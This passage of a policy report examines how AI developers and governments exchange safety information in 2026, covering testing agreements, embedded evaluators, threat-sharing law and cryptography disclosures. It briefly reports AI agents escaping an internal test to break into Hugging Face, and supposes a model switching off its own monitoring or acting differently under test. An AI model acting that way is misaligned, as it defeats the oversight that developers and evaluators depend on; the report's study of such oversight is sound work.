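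Official figures will not settle the question soon. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. Because the threshold is so high, the first summary may cover very few incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53 at all.

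A better measure would be the share of incidents that victims or journalists reveal before the developer does. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, and Reuters was first to report the hijacked German website. Anthropic seems to have been the first to disclose most of its own incidents. If the share revealed by others rises in 2027, companies are probably withholding more incidents.

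## Pre-release testing: who runs the tests and what the results may be used for

A pre-release test shows what a model could do while the developer can still hold it back, whereas an incident report comes after the harm or near miss. This makes test results more useful to officials but also riskier for the developer, because a government that wants to stop a release can use them as evidence before the model has any customers.

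### Why testing is easy to disrupt

American testing agreements are voluntary, so either side can withdraw, and a developer can do so without announcing it. It can deliver the model a week late, supply only the version with safeguards, or start attending meetings without the engineer who understands the filters. Testers can still examine the model after release, as any customer can, but by then criminals also have access to it.

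Better testing makes testers depend on the developer even more. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may come from models that a company still uses only internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. To examine these, testers need to see internal records and question staff. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the break-in supports its argument, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

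Developers also have to worry about how a government will use test results. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models after Amazon reported a flaw. That finding came from a company, but CAISI's announced terms don't rule out using its own test results to restrict models.

### The tester and the export-control office

The Commerce Department houses both CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. Both answer to the commerce secretary, so one person can receive a worrying test result and restrict the model because of it. This arrangement lets a secretary considering a ban get expert advice from his own department. But a developer that sends CAISI an unreleased model is also sending it to the department that could ban it.

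CAISI would struggle to resist a commerce secretary who wanted to use its test results in a dispute. It has no founding statute to protect its duties. TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported that Chris Fall resigned as director in July, and CAISI has had no permanent director since.

The White House has been taking more control of the unit. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would start answering to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI. A White House official attributed the change to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. The move would distance the testers somewhat from the export-control office but bring them closer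 to the White House, whose officials reportedly asked Anthropic in June to withdraw Fable 5.

Developers still seem to want a capable government tester. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, as ABC News reported.

### What the June order provides

The executive order of 2 June 2026 offers the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners receive it. It uses classified benchmarks, which are standard tests with secret contents, to decide which models qualify. The NSA administers these tests. The departments of Defense, Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce are also involved, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*.

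An earlier draft of the order allowed an access period of up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The shorter limit reduces how long officials can delay a developer by working slowly, but it also gives testers less time with an unfamiliar model. The final version added the commerce secretary to the officials involved in consultations.

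The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking, the order's process would not pick it up, and the government would depend on the developer's agreement with CAISI. Secrecy may also prevent a developer that doubts its result from checking the test. A developer in a dispute with the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, will probably doubt its result more.

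The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) suggests that the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order, so a developer can't assume that the government has no way to stop a release just because testing is voluntary.

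Anthropic took part in this process while it was suing the Pentagon. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the White House reviewed the completed framework with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August.

### What the bills would change

Anthropic has tried to get stronger protection by circulating a confidential bill in Congress. Politico published the bill on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), from The Next Web, reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

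If that rule covered export controls, it would have changed the June dispute considerably. Lutnick stopped Fable 5 with a letter that, according to Anthropic, contained no specifics. Under the bill he would have had to convince a judge. Amazon's finding would probably not have been enough, because weaker models could produce the same results. UK AISI's progress towards a universal jailbreak might not have been enough either, since an unfinished method is hard to present as an imminent catastrophe. A court hearing would protect developers from weak evidence, but it could also stop officials from acting on a serious danger that testers had only partly established.

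The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, so officials could not threaten the licence of an evaluator that worked with a developer they disliked. Without licensing, it would also be easier for a developer to choose an incompetent or overly friendly evaluator. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, though the company said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. A bipartisan discussion draft from June would create a federal framework and temporarily displace certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. If either proposal displaced California's reporting rules, a developer in conflict with the federal government could lose California as a separate authority to report to.

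### Four kinds of tester

CAISI is a unit inside a department. Congress could instead found a testing agency by statute, or developers could rely on a foreign institute or an independent evaluator. Each has a serious weakness during a dispute.

| | Unit inside a department, such as CAISI | Agency founded by statute | Foreign institute, such as UK AISI | Independent evaluator, such as METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
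| Access | Voluntary; often includes models without safeguards | The law could require it | Voluntary; a US export order can end it | Voluntary; can include internal records and staff |
| Independence | The secretary can redirect it | The law can protect its duties, but posts may stay empty | Outside US control, but may share findings with US officials | Outside government, but needs the developer's permission |
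| Classified knowledge | Available from US agencies | Available if staff have clearance | Available from British agencies; US secrets only if shared | Usually none |
| Power to act | None itself, but its secretary can restrict a model | Whatever Congress grants | None over a US developer | Can publish, often with redactions |

The United States has no statutory agency for testing AI, but it has one for cars. According to ABC News, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes what it learns and sets national safety standards. It can buy a car from a dealer, so an angry manufacturer can't prevent the test. An AI agency would need a legal right to demand frontier models without safeguards, because nobody sells them. With that right, it could keep testing during a lawsuit. But if it could also block releases, developers would have reason to be guarded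 with it, as they do with any regulator that can punish them.

UK AISI avoids some of this because the US government can't dismiss its staff or direct its work. But in June the US government cut off UK AISI's access to two models without sanctioning the institute itself. Foreign testing works best for a developer in conflict with its own government when that government is willing to leave the testers alone.

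### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An independent evaluator can keep working after a developer and a government stop cooperating. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

Anthropic started with METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate OpenAI's July break-in. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic cannot stop them from publishing their conclusions, but it can require some redactions.

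Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, so readers knew important evidence was missing but could not judge it themselves.

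This matters more in AI than in ordinary auditing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" because the science of how people might lose control of AI is so young. Developers don't make standard safety claims that an auditor can check, and there are no settled ways to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Outside researchers therefore need to see the evidence behind a conclusion, which redactions prevent.

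Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also questions whether METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, that it is socially close to AI companies and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, but it has still criticised Anthropic in public. In October, its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", although METR's best guess was that the risk was low. Gyges is right about authority, however, because Anthropic could end METR's access, whereas a bank can't lawfully turn away its supervisors.

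OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November. It chose four assessors, each with a narrower task:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward | METR sets its priorities within the agreed run and access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
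| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception | Six weeks; OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models can't be published |
| Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models | Training and alignment | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

In general, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of Transluce's own assessment. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment. If the two sides disagree, Transluce can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive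 the unredacted report.

Giving that committee the complete report is a useful protection, since someone other than OpenAI's managers will see what the managers removed. But Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI may be retreating from the original pledge.

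These assessments could replace only part of a government's testing. OpenAI's four assessors are studying alignment and monitoring, not whether a model can help someone build a weapon. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, but outside evaluators generally lack the secret knowledge that government weapons specialists have. If CAISI stopped testing a developer's models, outside evaluators could still look for signs of deception, but they couldn't answer some of the most serious questions about weapons.

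### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside a company need its employees to speak frankly with them. Events at OpenAI in October 2026 suggest that a developer can strain this relationship without government involvement.

On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

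The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company has good reasons to control what leaves its systems, and not every disclosure to an evaluator is proper. But if Korbak's account is accurate, OpenAI dismissed someone partly over contact with an organisation whose work depends on such contact. Even employees who believe OpenAI's account may now check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's question.

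The November agreements deal with part of this problem. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. This stops OpenAI from quietly suppressing a finding, but employees also need to know what they can tell an evaluator without risking their jobs.

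### The White House Accord

The government has also started to promote outside evaluation. On 29 September 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Amodei signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which the White House lists as SpaceX.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that monitoring, and hire an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal requirements. Amodei told reporters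 it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The accord set no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies had agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, no deadline applies to the audits themselves. A company could therefore hire an auditor on time and wait a year for the first report.

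Auditors report to company boards, so a dispute with the government should not interrupt their work. This arrangement also means the government may never see a worrying result. The administration has not explained how it will check that companies are complying.

The accord is not entirely separate from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's case against the company, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the deadlines. If the task force later asks to see audit results, Anthropic will have to consider that Michael may read them.

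### A flaw found in the week of a lawsuit

Suppose Heron's developer plans to release a new version in three weeks. On Tuesday, a tester finds a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards and produces detailed instructions for one stage of making a chemical weapon. On Thursday, in an unrelated dispute, the US government sues the developer over a cancelled defence contract.

If CAISI found it, government specialists could determine whether the instructions would work. They would normally explain the problem to Heron's engineers and test the repair. After Thursday, the developer's lawyers might insist on approving every message, which could take up much of the three weeks. The government's lawyers could also ask CAISI for the result, and the commerce secretary could restrict Heron before the engineers had finished the repair. If the developer stopped cooperating to avoid this, it might release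 Heron with a repair that nobody outside the company had checked.

A continuation clause would keep the engineers and testers working together. A use limit could keep the result out of the contract case but still let officials act if Heron was about to be released with the flaw. The officials deciding whether to restrict Heron should have to give the developer the finding in writing and ask CAISI whether the repair works. A total ban on using test results would be hard to defend, because the government would know about a serious danger and be unable to act on it.

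A statutory agency could require the developer to keep supplying Heron and, if Congress gave it that power, delay the release until the repair passed. The developer might claim the delay was retaliation over the lawsuit. Published criteria would help a court decide, since the agency would have to show that it would delay any model with the same flaw. The criteria would help less if the president could fire the agency's head for approving the release.

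UK AISI could report the flaw to the developer without going through the US government. British specialists might be able to judge the instructions, and the lawsuit would give them no reason to stop work. But UK AISI might warn CAISI, and the result would then reach the department that could restrict Heron. A US export order could also end UK AISI's access before it had tested the repair. If the British government were suing the developer, UK AISI would face many of the same pressures as CAISI.

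An independent evaluator working in the developer's offices could talk to the engineers that afternoon. But it might not know whether the instructions were correct, and only government employees could tell it. If the developer released Heron anyway, the evaluator could publish a warning, but it would have to leave out the prompt and the instructions, and the developer might redact more. The government could also subpoena the evaluator's notes.

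The evaluator would be better able to assess a flaw that required no classified knowledge. If Heron had switched off its own monitoring during a test, for example, the evaluator could study the logs, repeat the test and check the repair. For the chemical flaw, the developer could arrange in advance for a named government specialist to answer the evaluator's technical questions during a dispute. A specialist who confirmed that the instructions worked could hardly keep that from the rest of the government, so the developer would still need an agreement on how the government could use the information.

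## Information sharing: warnings about threats and dangerous capabilities

Besides running formal tests and reporting incidents, developers and governments often warn each other about threats such as a hacking group's new method, a flaw in a widely used program, or an unreleased model that has become much better at something dangerous. Unlike an incident report, such a warning often comes before any harm, and both sides usually gain from it.

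Suppose Heron's maker notices that a group of users is searching for weaknesses in hospital software. The company can close their accounts, but it can't see what they do next on a rival's model. Intelligence officials may already know about the group, and the rival may have them as customers too. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face threats from foreign states that no company can handle alone, and they want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies. The experts they consulted ranked information and incident sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness.

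### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main legal protection for such warnings in the United States. It covers "cyber threat indicators", which include software vulnerabilities, ways of defeating a security control and signs that an attacker is scouting a network. It also covers defensive measures against these threats. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat.

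| Protection | What it does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Blocks lawsuits over sharing that follows the Act's rules | A company that sends information to the government electronically generally has to use the Department of Homeland Security's system |
| Antitrust | Lets competitors exchange threat information and help one another respond | Doesn't cover prices, customer lists or future competitive plans |
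| Regulatory use | Stops federal and state authorities from using the information to regulate a company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | Officials can still use it to inform cybersecurity rules |
| Public records | Exempts the information from public records requests | Agencies can still share it with one another for permitted purposes |

The third protection limits how shared information can be used, and it is stronger than the Pentagon's rule on cyber incident reports. But it has two gaps that matter in a dispute. It covers only lawful activities, so a company that may have broken the law can't rely on it. It also restricts regulation without mentioning purchasing, so a procurement official could argue that dropping a supplier is not regulating it.

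The Act also fits AI imperfectly, because Congress wrote it to protect computer systems. A warning that criminals are using Heron to break into hospital computers would probably qualify, but a warning that Heron can help someone make a chemical weapon probably would not, since the danger is to people rather than computer systems. A warning about a jailbreak may or may not qualify, depending on what the jailbreak lets an attacker do.

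### A protection that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act an expiry date, and its protections lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025. Congress has since extended the law for short periods, with further gaps. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports two lapses by November 2026, while *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reports "a handful". Information that companies shared before a lapse stays protected, but new warnings are unprotected until Congress renews the law.

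In September 2026 Congress extended the Act to 11 December. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries then asked for an extension through 2035. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would extend the Act again, but only to 19 March 2027.

Few people involved seem to object to sharing threat information. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal of the law that protects sharing from disputes. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). The renewal has therefore become leverage in a separate dispute. Democrats will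 take over the committee in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

It is unclear whether companies shared less during the lapses. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) reports that industry groups and federal officials warned that they might, but those were predictions from people who wanted the law renewed. The first lapse lasted only about six weeks, so many companies may have carried on under existing contracts and hoped Congress would act. Automated feeds of threat data would be fairly easy to count before, during and after a lapse, but those counts would not show whether engineers made fewer phone calls because lawyers advised against them.

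### A clearinghouse, and sharing between competitors

The executive order of 2 June 2026 also called for a vulnerability clearinghouse, a central point for collecting reports of software flaws and getting them to people who can fix them. This could help when AI models find flaws faster than software owners can repair them. The number of flaws repaired will be a better measure of its success than the number of reports collected. A developer that distrusts the government would want to know who else can read its reports. The order created no right that a company could enforce, so the developer would have to rely on the 2015 Act for protection during the periods when it is in force.

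Developers can also warn one another directly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, announced in 2025 that its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and ways of exploiting them, and capabilities that could endanger national security or public safety.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much this has produced, because useful warnings are mostly confidential. Wang and colleagues found that the Forum's six members at the time had the six highest scores for keeping their 2023 commitments to the White House. This is weak evidence that the Forum works. Two of the 30 scoring indicators were about having a forum for sharing information, so membership could directly raise a company's score. The members were also mostly large companies with the staff to document what they did, and the scores predate the Forum's agreement.

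A forum of companies has an advantage when one member is in conflict with its government, because officials don't control who belongs or who receives warnings. Google could keep warning Anthropic about a jailbreak even if every federal agency had stopped speaking to Anthropic. The Pentagon's ban showed how a government could still interfere. Defense Secretary Hegseth's February announcement barred military suppliers from commercial dealings with Anthropic, and several of Anthropic's fellow members sell to the military. An unpaid warning is hardly a commercial dealing, but before a court blocked the announcement, a cautious company lawyer might have told engineers to stop contacting Anthropic.

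The Forum could reduce this risk by stating in its rules that warnings go to every affected member, regardless of its relations with a government. It would also need a rule for members who tell officials about another member's flaw, because Amazon's June report about Fable 5 showed how much such a report can damage the developer. The rule might require a member to tell the affected developer and a technical agency at the same time, as the Huawei evaluation centre told Huawei and British officials. This would be better than banning such reports, which would hide dangers from the government.

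Antitrust law allows more information sharing than companies sometimes think. Competitors may talk to each other as long as they don't make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC stated that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and the 2015 Act added its exemption. Two developers can exchange the details of an attack and test each other's fixes.

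Warnings about capabilities carry more antitrust risk than warnings about threats. If Heron's maker tells rivals that its next model can design dangerous viruses, it may also reveal what it plans to sell and when. Each rival can decide on its own to test more carefully, but if they all agree to delay their releases, a court might treat that as competitors restricting supply, however good their reasons. The companies could ask the Justice Department to review the plan beforehand, but its answer would only state how the department currently intends to enforce the law. A company in conflict with the administration would be safer with a statutory exemption that doesn't expire every few months.

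### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both told the US government before the public, although the FTC was investigating both companies over safety incidents. The agencies Anthropic told included the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, even though Anthropic was still under the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation.

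| When | Who learned | How |
|---|---|---|
| From summer 2026 | The NSA and CAISI | Private talks with Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google |
| By 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Its US partner told it through classified channels |
| 2 December | Operators of sensitive US networks, and the public | US agencies announced that companies had disclosed discoveries, without naming the affected algorithms |
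| 5 December | The public, from the companies | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the findings in a joint statement |

The first row comes from *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). According to the summary of this report in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The summer talks were about unexpectedly fast progress in the relevant mathematics, so the companies may have found the specific weaknesses later. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI say in their joint statement that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't check this because the companies are not publishing exact discovery dates.

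The government also shared information. The NSA and two other agencies said they had assessed the threat "in consultation with these technology companies" and found no immediate and widespread danger. The companies consulted officials about what to disclose and when. They also backed the government's call to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, had publicly supported that call on 2 December.

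Britain learned of the new encryption threat from the American government. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He referred them to the NSA when asked who had made it and why the details were secret. This route worked, but it depends on the American government being willing to share. If the two countries were in a dispute, as they were over access to AI models in September, Britain might need American developers to warn it directly, and those developers would have to decide whether to do so against their own government's wishes.

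The public communication went less well. On 30 November Anthropic had published separate research on a theoretical weakness in some post-quantum methods, and many people confused the two findings. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes a "messy and confusing" process in which missing details fed fears that banks and much of the internet would soon be vulnerable. Cryptocurrency prices plunged. Officials had good reason to withhold the methods, since attackers could use them, but the first US warning didn't make clear whether it referred to Anthropic's published research. The NCSC said the next day that the two were separate, and the companies confirmed this only on 5 December. The US agencies could have said so in their first warning without giving attackers much help.

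### Why this channel held

Shared interest explains much of this cooperation. Both sides rely on cryptography, the government to protect its secrets and the developers to protect their models and customers. Neither could solve the problem alone, because the NSA needed to know about the weaknesses before it could tell operators to hurry, and the companies needed the government's help to get thousands of other organisations to change their systems.

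It also helped that nobody at either company was to blame for the weaknesses. They had always existed in the mathematics, so the FTC could not easily use them as evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI had been careless. Others were also likely to discover them, because if one company's models could find the weaknesses, a rival's probably could too. In the simple model of incident reporting, a company could therefore expect to lose much less by reporting than by staying silent.

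Legal protection probably mattered less. The 2015 Act was in force throughout these months, but the companies reportedly went to the NSA and CAISI. The Act's protection from lawsuits may not have applied unless they also used Homeland Security's system. A company might still have feared being sued if attackers exploited a weakness it had known about but not reported.

Habit seems to have helped the information reach the right people. Anthropic and OpenAI had worked with CAISI and its predecessor for about two years, and cryptographers usually warn those affected before publishing an attack. Anthropic also took its less urgent research on post-quantum methods to outside cryptographers and the US government before publication, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Anthropic could hardly have feared that staying silent about a theoretical result would lead to disaster, so it seems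 to have shared this research as a matter of routine.

*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports another explanation from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who linked responsible conduct by the companies to their commitments in the White House Accord. But the private talks had started in the summer, before the companies signed the accord on 29 September. Anthropic's June promises of earlier access and warnings fit the dates better, though they can't explain why OpenAI and Google also came forward.

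I think shared interest and the absence of blame mostly explain this openness. If so, the case is encouraging for warnings about outside threats, but it gives little reason to expect the same openness when a warning would embarrass the developer or make it lose a product.

### What a developer would still withhold

The cryptography warnings may already have done some harm. VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause the research, though it was unclear whether all of them did. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after secret reviews. Wheatley (2026) reported in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* that the NSA was considering tighter restrictions. The NSA disputed the reports of a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), so the request is not an established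 fact. Anthropic and OpenAI argued in their joint statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

If officials did ask for a pause, they may have been right, since intelligence officials reportedly feared that China could steal the work. But a developer that expects to have its research paused if it warns the government has a reason to delay the warning. It could wait until the result was certain, or describe a dangerous capability as general progress in mathematics. The 2015 Act would offer little protection, because an informal request to pause is not a regulation or an enforcement action.

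Developers also have reasons to keep quiet about their own security. If Heron's maker finds that foreign hackers have reached its research computers, other developers urgently need to know how the hackers got in. But officials who learn of the breach might conclude that the company can't be trusted with such a powerful model. This is a realistic problem. Constantin notes a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers.

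A developer might describe a new capability but withhold how it trained the model, how much computing power it used and how soon it could advance the capability further. Officials need some of these details to judge how long others will take to catch up. Competitors would want the same details, and the government works closely with several of them.

The hardest warning to give may be one about the government's own conduct. A developer might suspect that an agency was using its model in a way the model couldn't safely handle. It could reasonably decide not to ask about this after the Pentagon held an Anthropic executive's questions about military use against the company.

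## The arguments for and against insulation

A rule that protected a developer's warnings would also stop officials from using some of what they know, so it needs a better justification than the developer's convenience. The argument for insulation has four premises:

1. Governments need safety information that developers hold.
2. Disputes interrupt or distort the flow of that information.
3. Insulation costs the state little legitimate power.
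4. An insulated body can still answer to the public.

If all four are true, governments should protect their safety channels before the next dispute begins. Each of them faces a serious objection.

### Could governments compel the information instead?

A government doesn't have to rely on a developer's goodwill, because it can subpoena documents, require reports by law or, as the Pentagon threatened in February, use the Defense Production Act. Compulsion can also uncover information that companies prefer to keep private, such as the undisclosed incidents that California alleges in its suit against OpenAI.

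But investigators have to know what to ask for, and somebody has to have written the information down. An engineer's suspicion that a model behaves differently when it detects a test may not be in any document. Investigations also tend to start late. California opened its inquiry in September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

At a July court hearing, reported live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), James Harlow argued for the Justice Department that the military can't take a frontier model apart and check it against its specifications, as it can with a rifle. He said the developer knows the model far better than its customers do, and any update might contain a new restriction that they can't see, so the Pentagon has to trust developers to be forthright. Harlow was defending the ban on Anthropic, but his argument implies that compulsion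 isn't enough, because officials depend on candour that no subpoena can guarantee.

The first premise is therefore true of only some information. A legal duty works well for basic facts, such as whether an incident happened and which model was involved, but officials need willing cooperation for early warnings, explanations and help with tests.

### Did mutual need keep the information flowing?

Much of the safety work between Anthropic and the government continued in 2026 without any rule to protect it, perhaps because each side needs the other too much to stop. At the July hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, said most agencies had kept working with the company. Two had paused contracts, and he knew of none that had cancelled one since the March injunction.

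Mongan's account only weakly supports that view. He was describing a period when a court had blocked most of the ban, and he admitted that Anthropic had only second-hand information about which agencies were winding down their use of Claude. Many of the contracts were for ordinary use of the product. Mutual need also did not prevent the pause in nuclear work in March.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the case for the ban, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon had stopped all updates from Anthropic and frozen the code (Senator Mark Kelly's office, *In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*). The Pentagon needed Claude, which US forces were using in operations against Iran at the time. The freeze kept Anthropic from tampering with the model, but it would also have kept the company from correcting a dangerous fault if it had found one. No public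 evidence shows that it did.

Distortion is harder to detect than interruption. Michael told the senators that Anthropic's questions about Claude's use in the raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, had helped convince the department that the company was unreliable. Kelly, a Democrat and Navy veteran, replied that leaders make better decisions when people ask them hard questions. In court, Judge Lin asked whether the executive might only have wondered if using Claude there was a good idea. Harlow said the record ruled this out and that the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. The exact question is still secret, so an engineer with a similar worry can't tell which wording would be safe.

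Michael answered the charge that he punishes questions by saying, reasonably, that every other major AI company had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If so, a dispute with one developer might leave the others' safety channels untouched. Kelly suggested that the others had agreed because they saw what happened to Anthropic. Michael denied this, except perhaps in OpenAI's case.

Mutual need seems to protect work that both sides want soon. It gives much less protection to slow research and to warnings that one side would rather not hear, and insulation would matter most for these.

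### The case for political control

The third premise meets the most resistance, because many people think elected officials should be free to act on whatever they learn. Michael said in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026) that Congress passes laws, the president signs them, agencies write regulations and everyone else complies. He would not "let any one company dictate a new set of policies" on top of that. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell likewise said that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026).

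Michael gave a more practical version of the argument in a podcast interview. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026), a post on a military blog whose author agrees with him, prints a transcript. Michael argued that aircraft makers don't tell the government where it may fly their planes. He recalled asking Anthropic how the military could use Claude against a Chinese hypersonic missile with only two minutes to respond, and said the company told him to call. He added that Anthropic later denied this. The blogger compared Anthropic's terms to the national restrictions he had to plan around in Afghanistan, where some countries' troops could not leave their bases.

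The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by former Trump officials, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks it can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". He sees a risk whenever a supplier can withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology, even if the supplier means no harm. O’Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that operational control "can't rest with a private permission structure".

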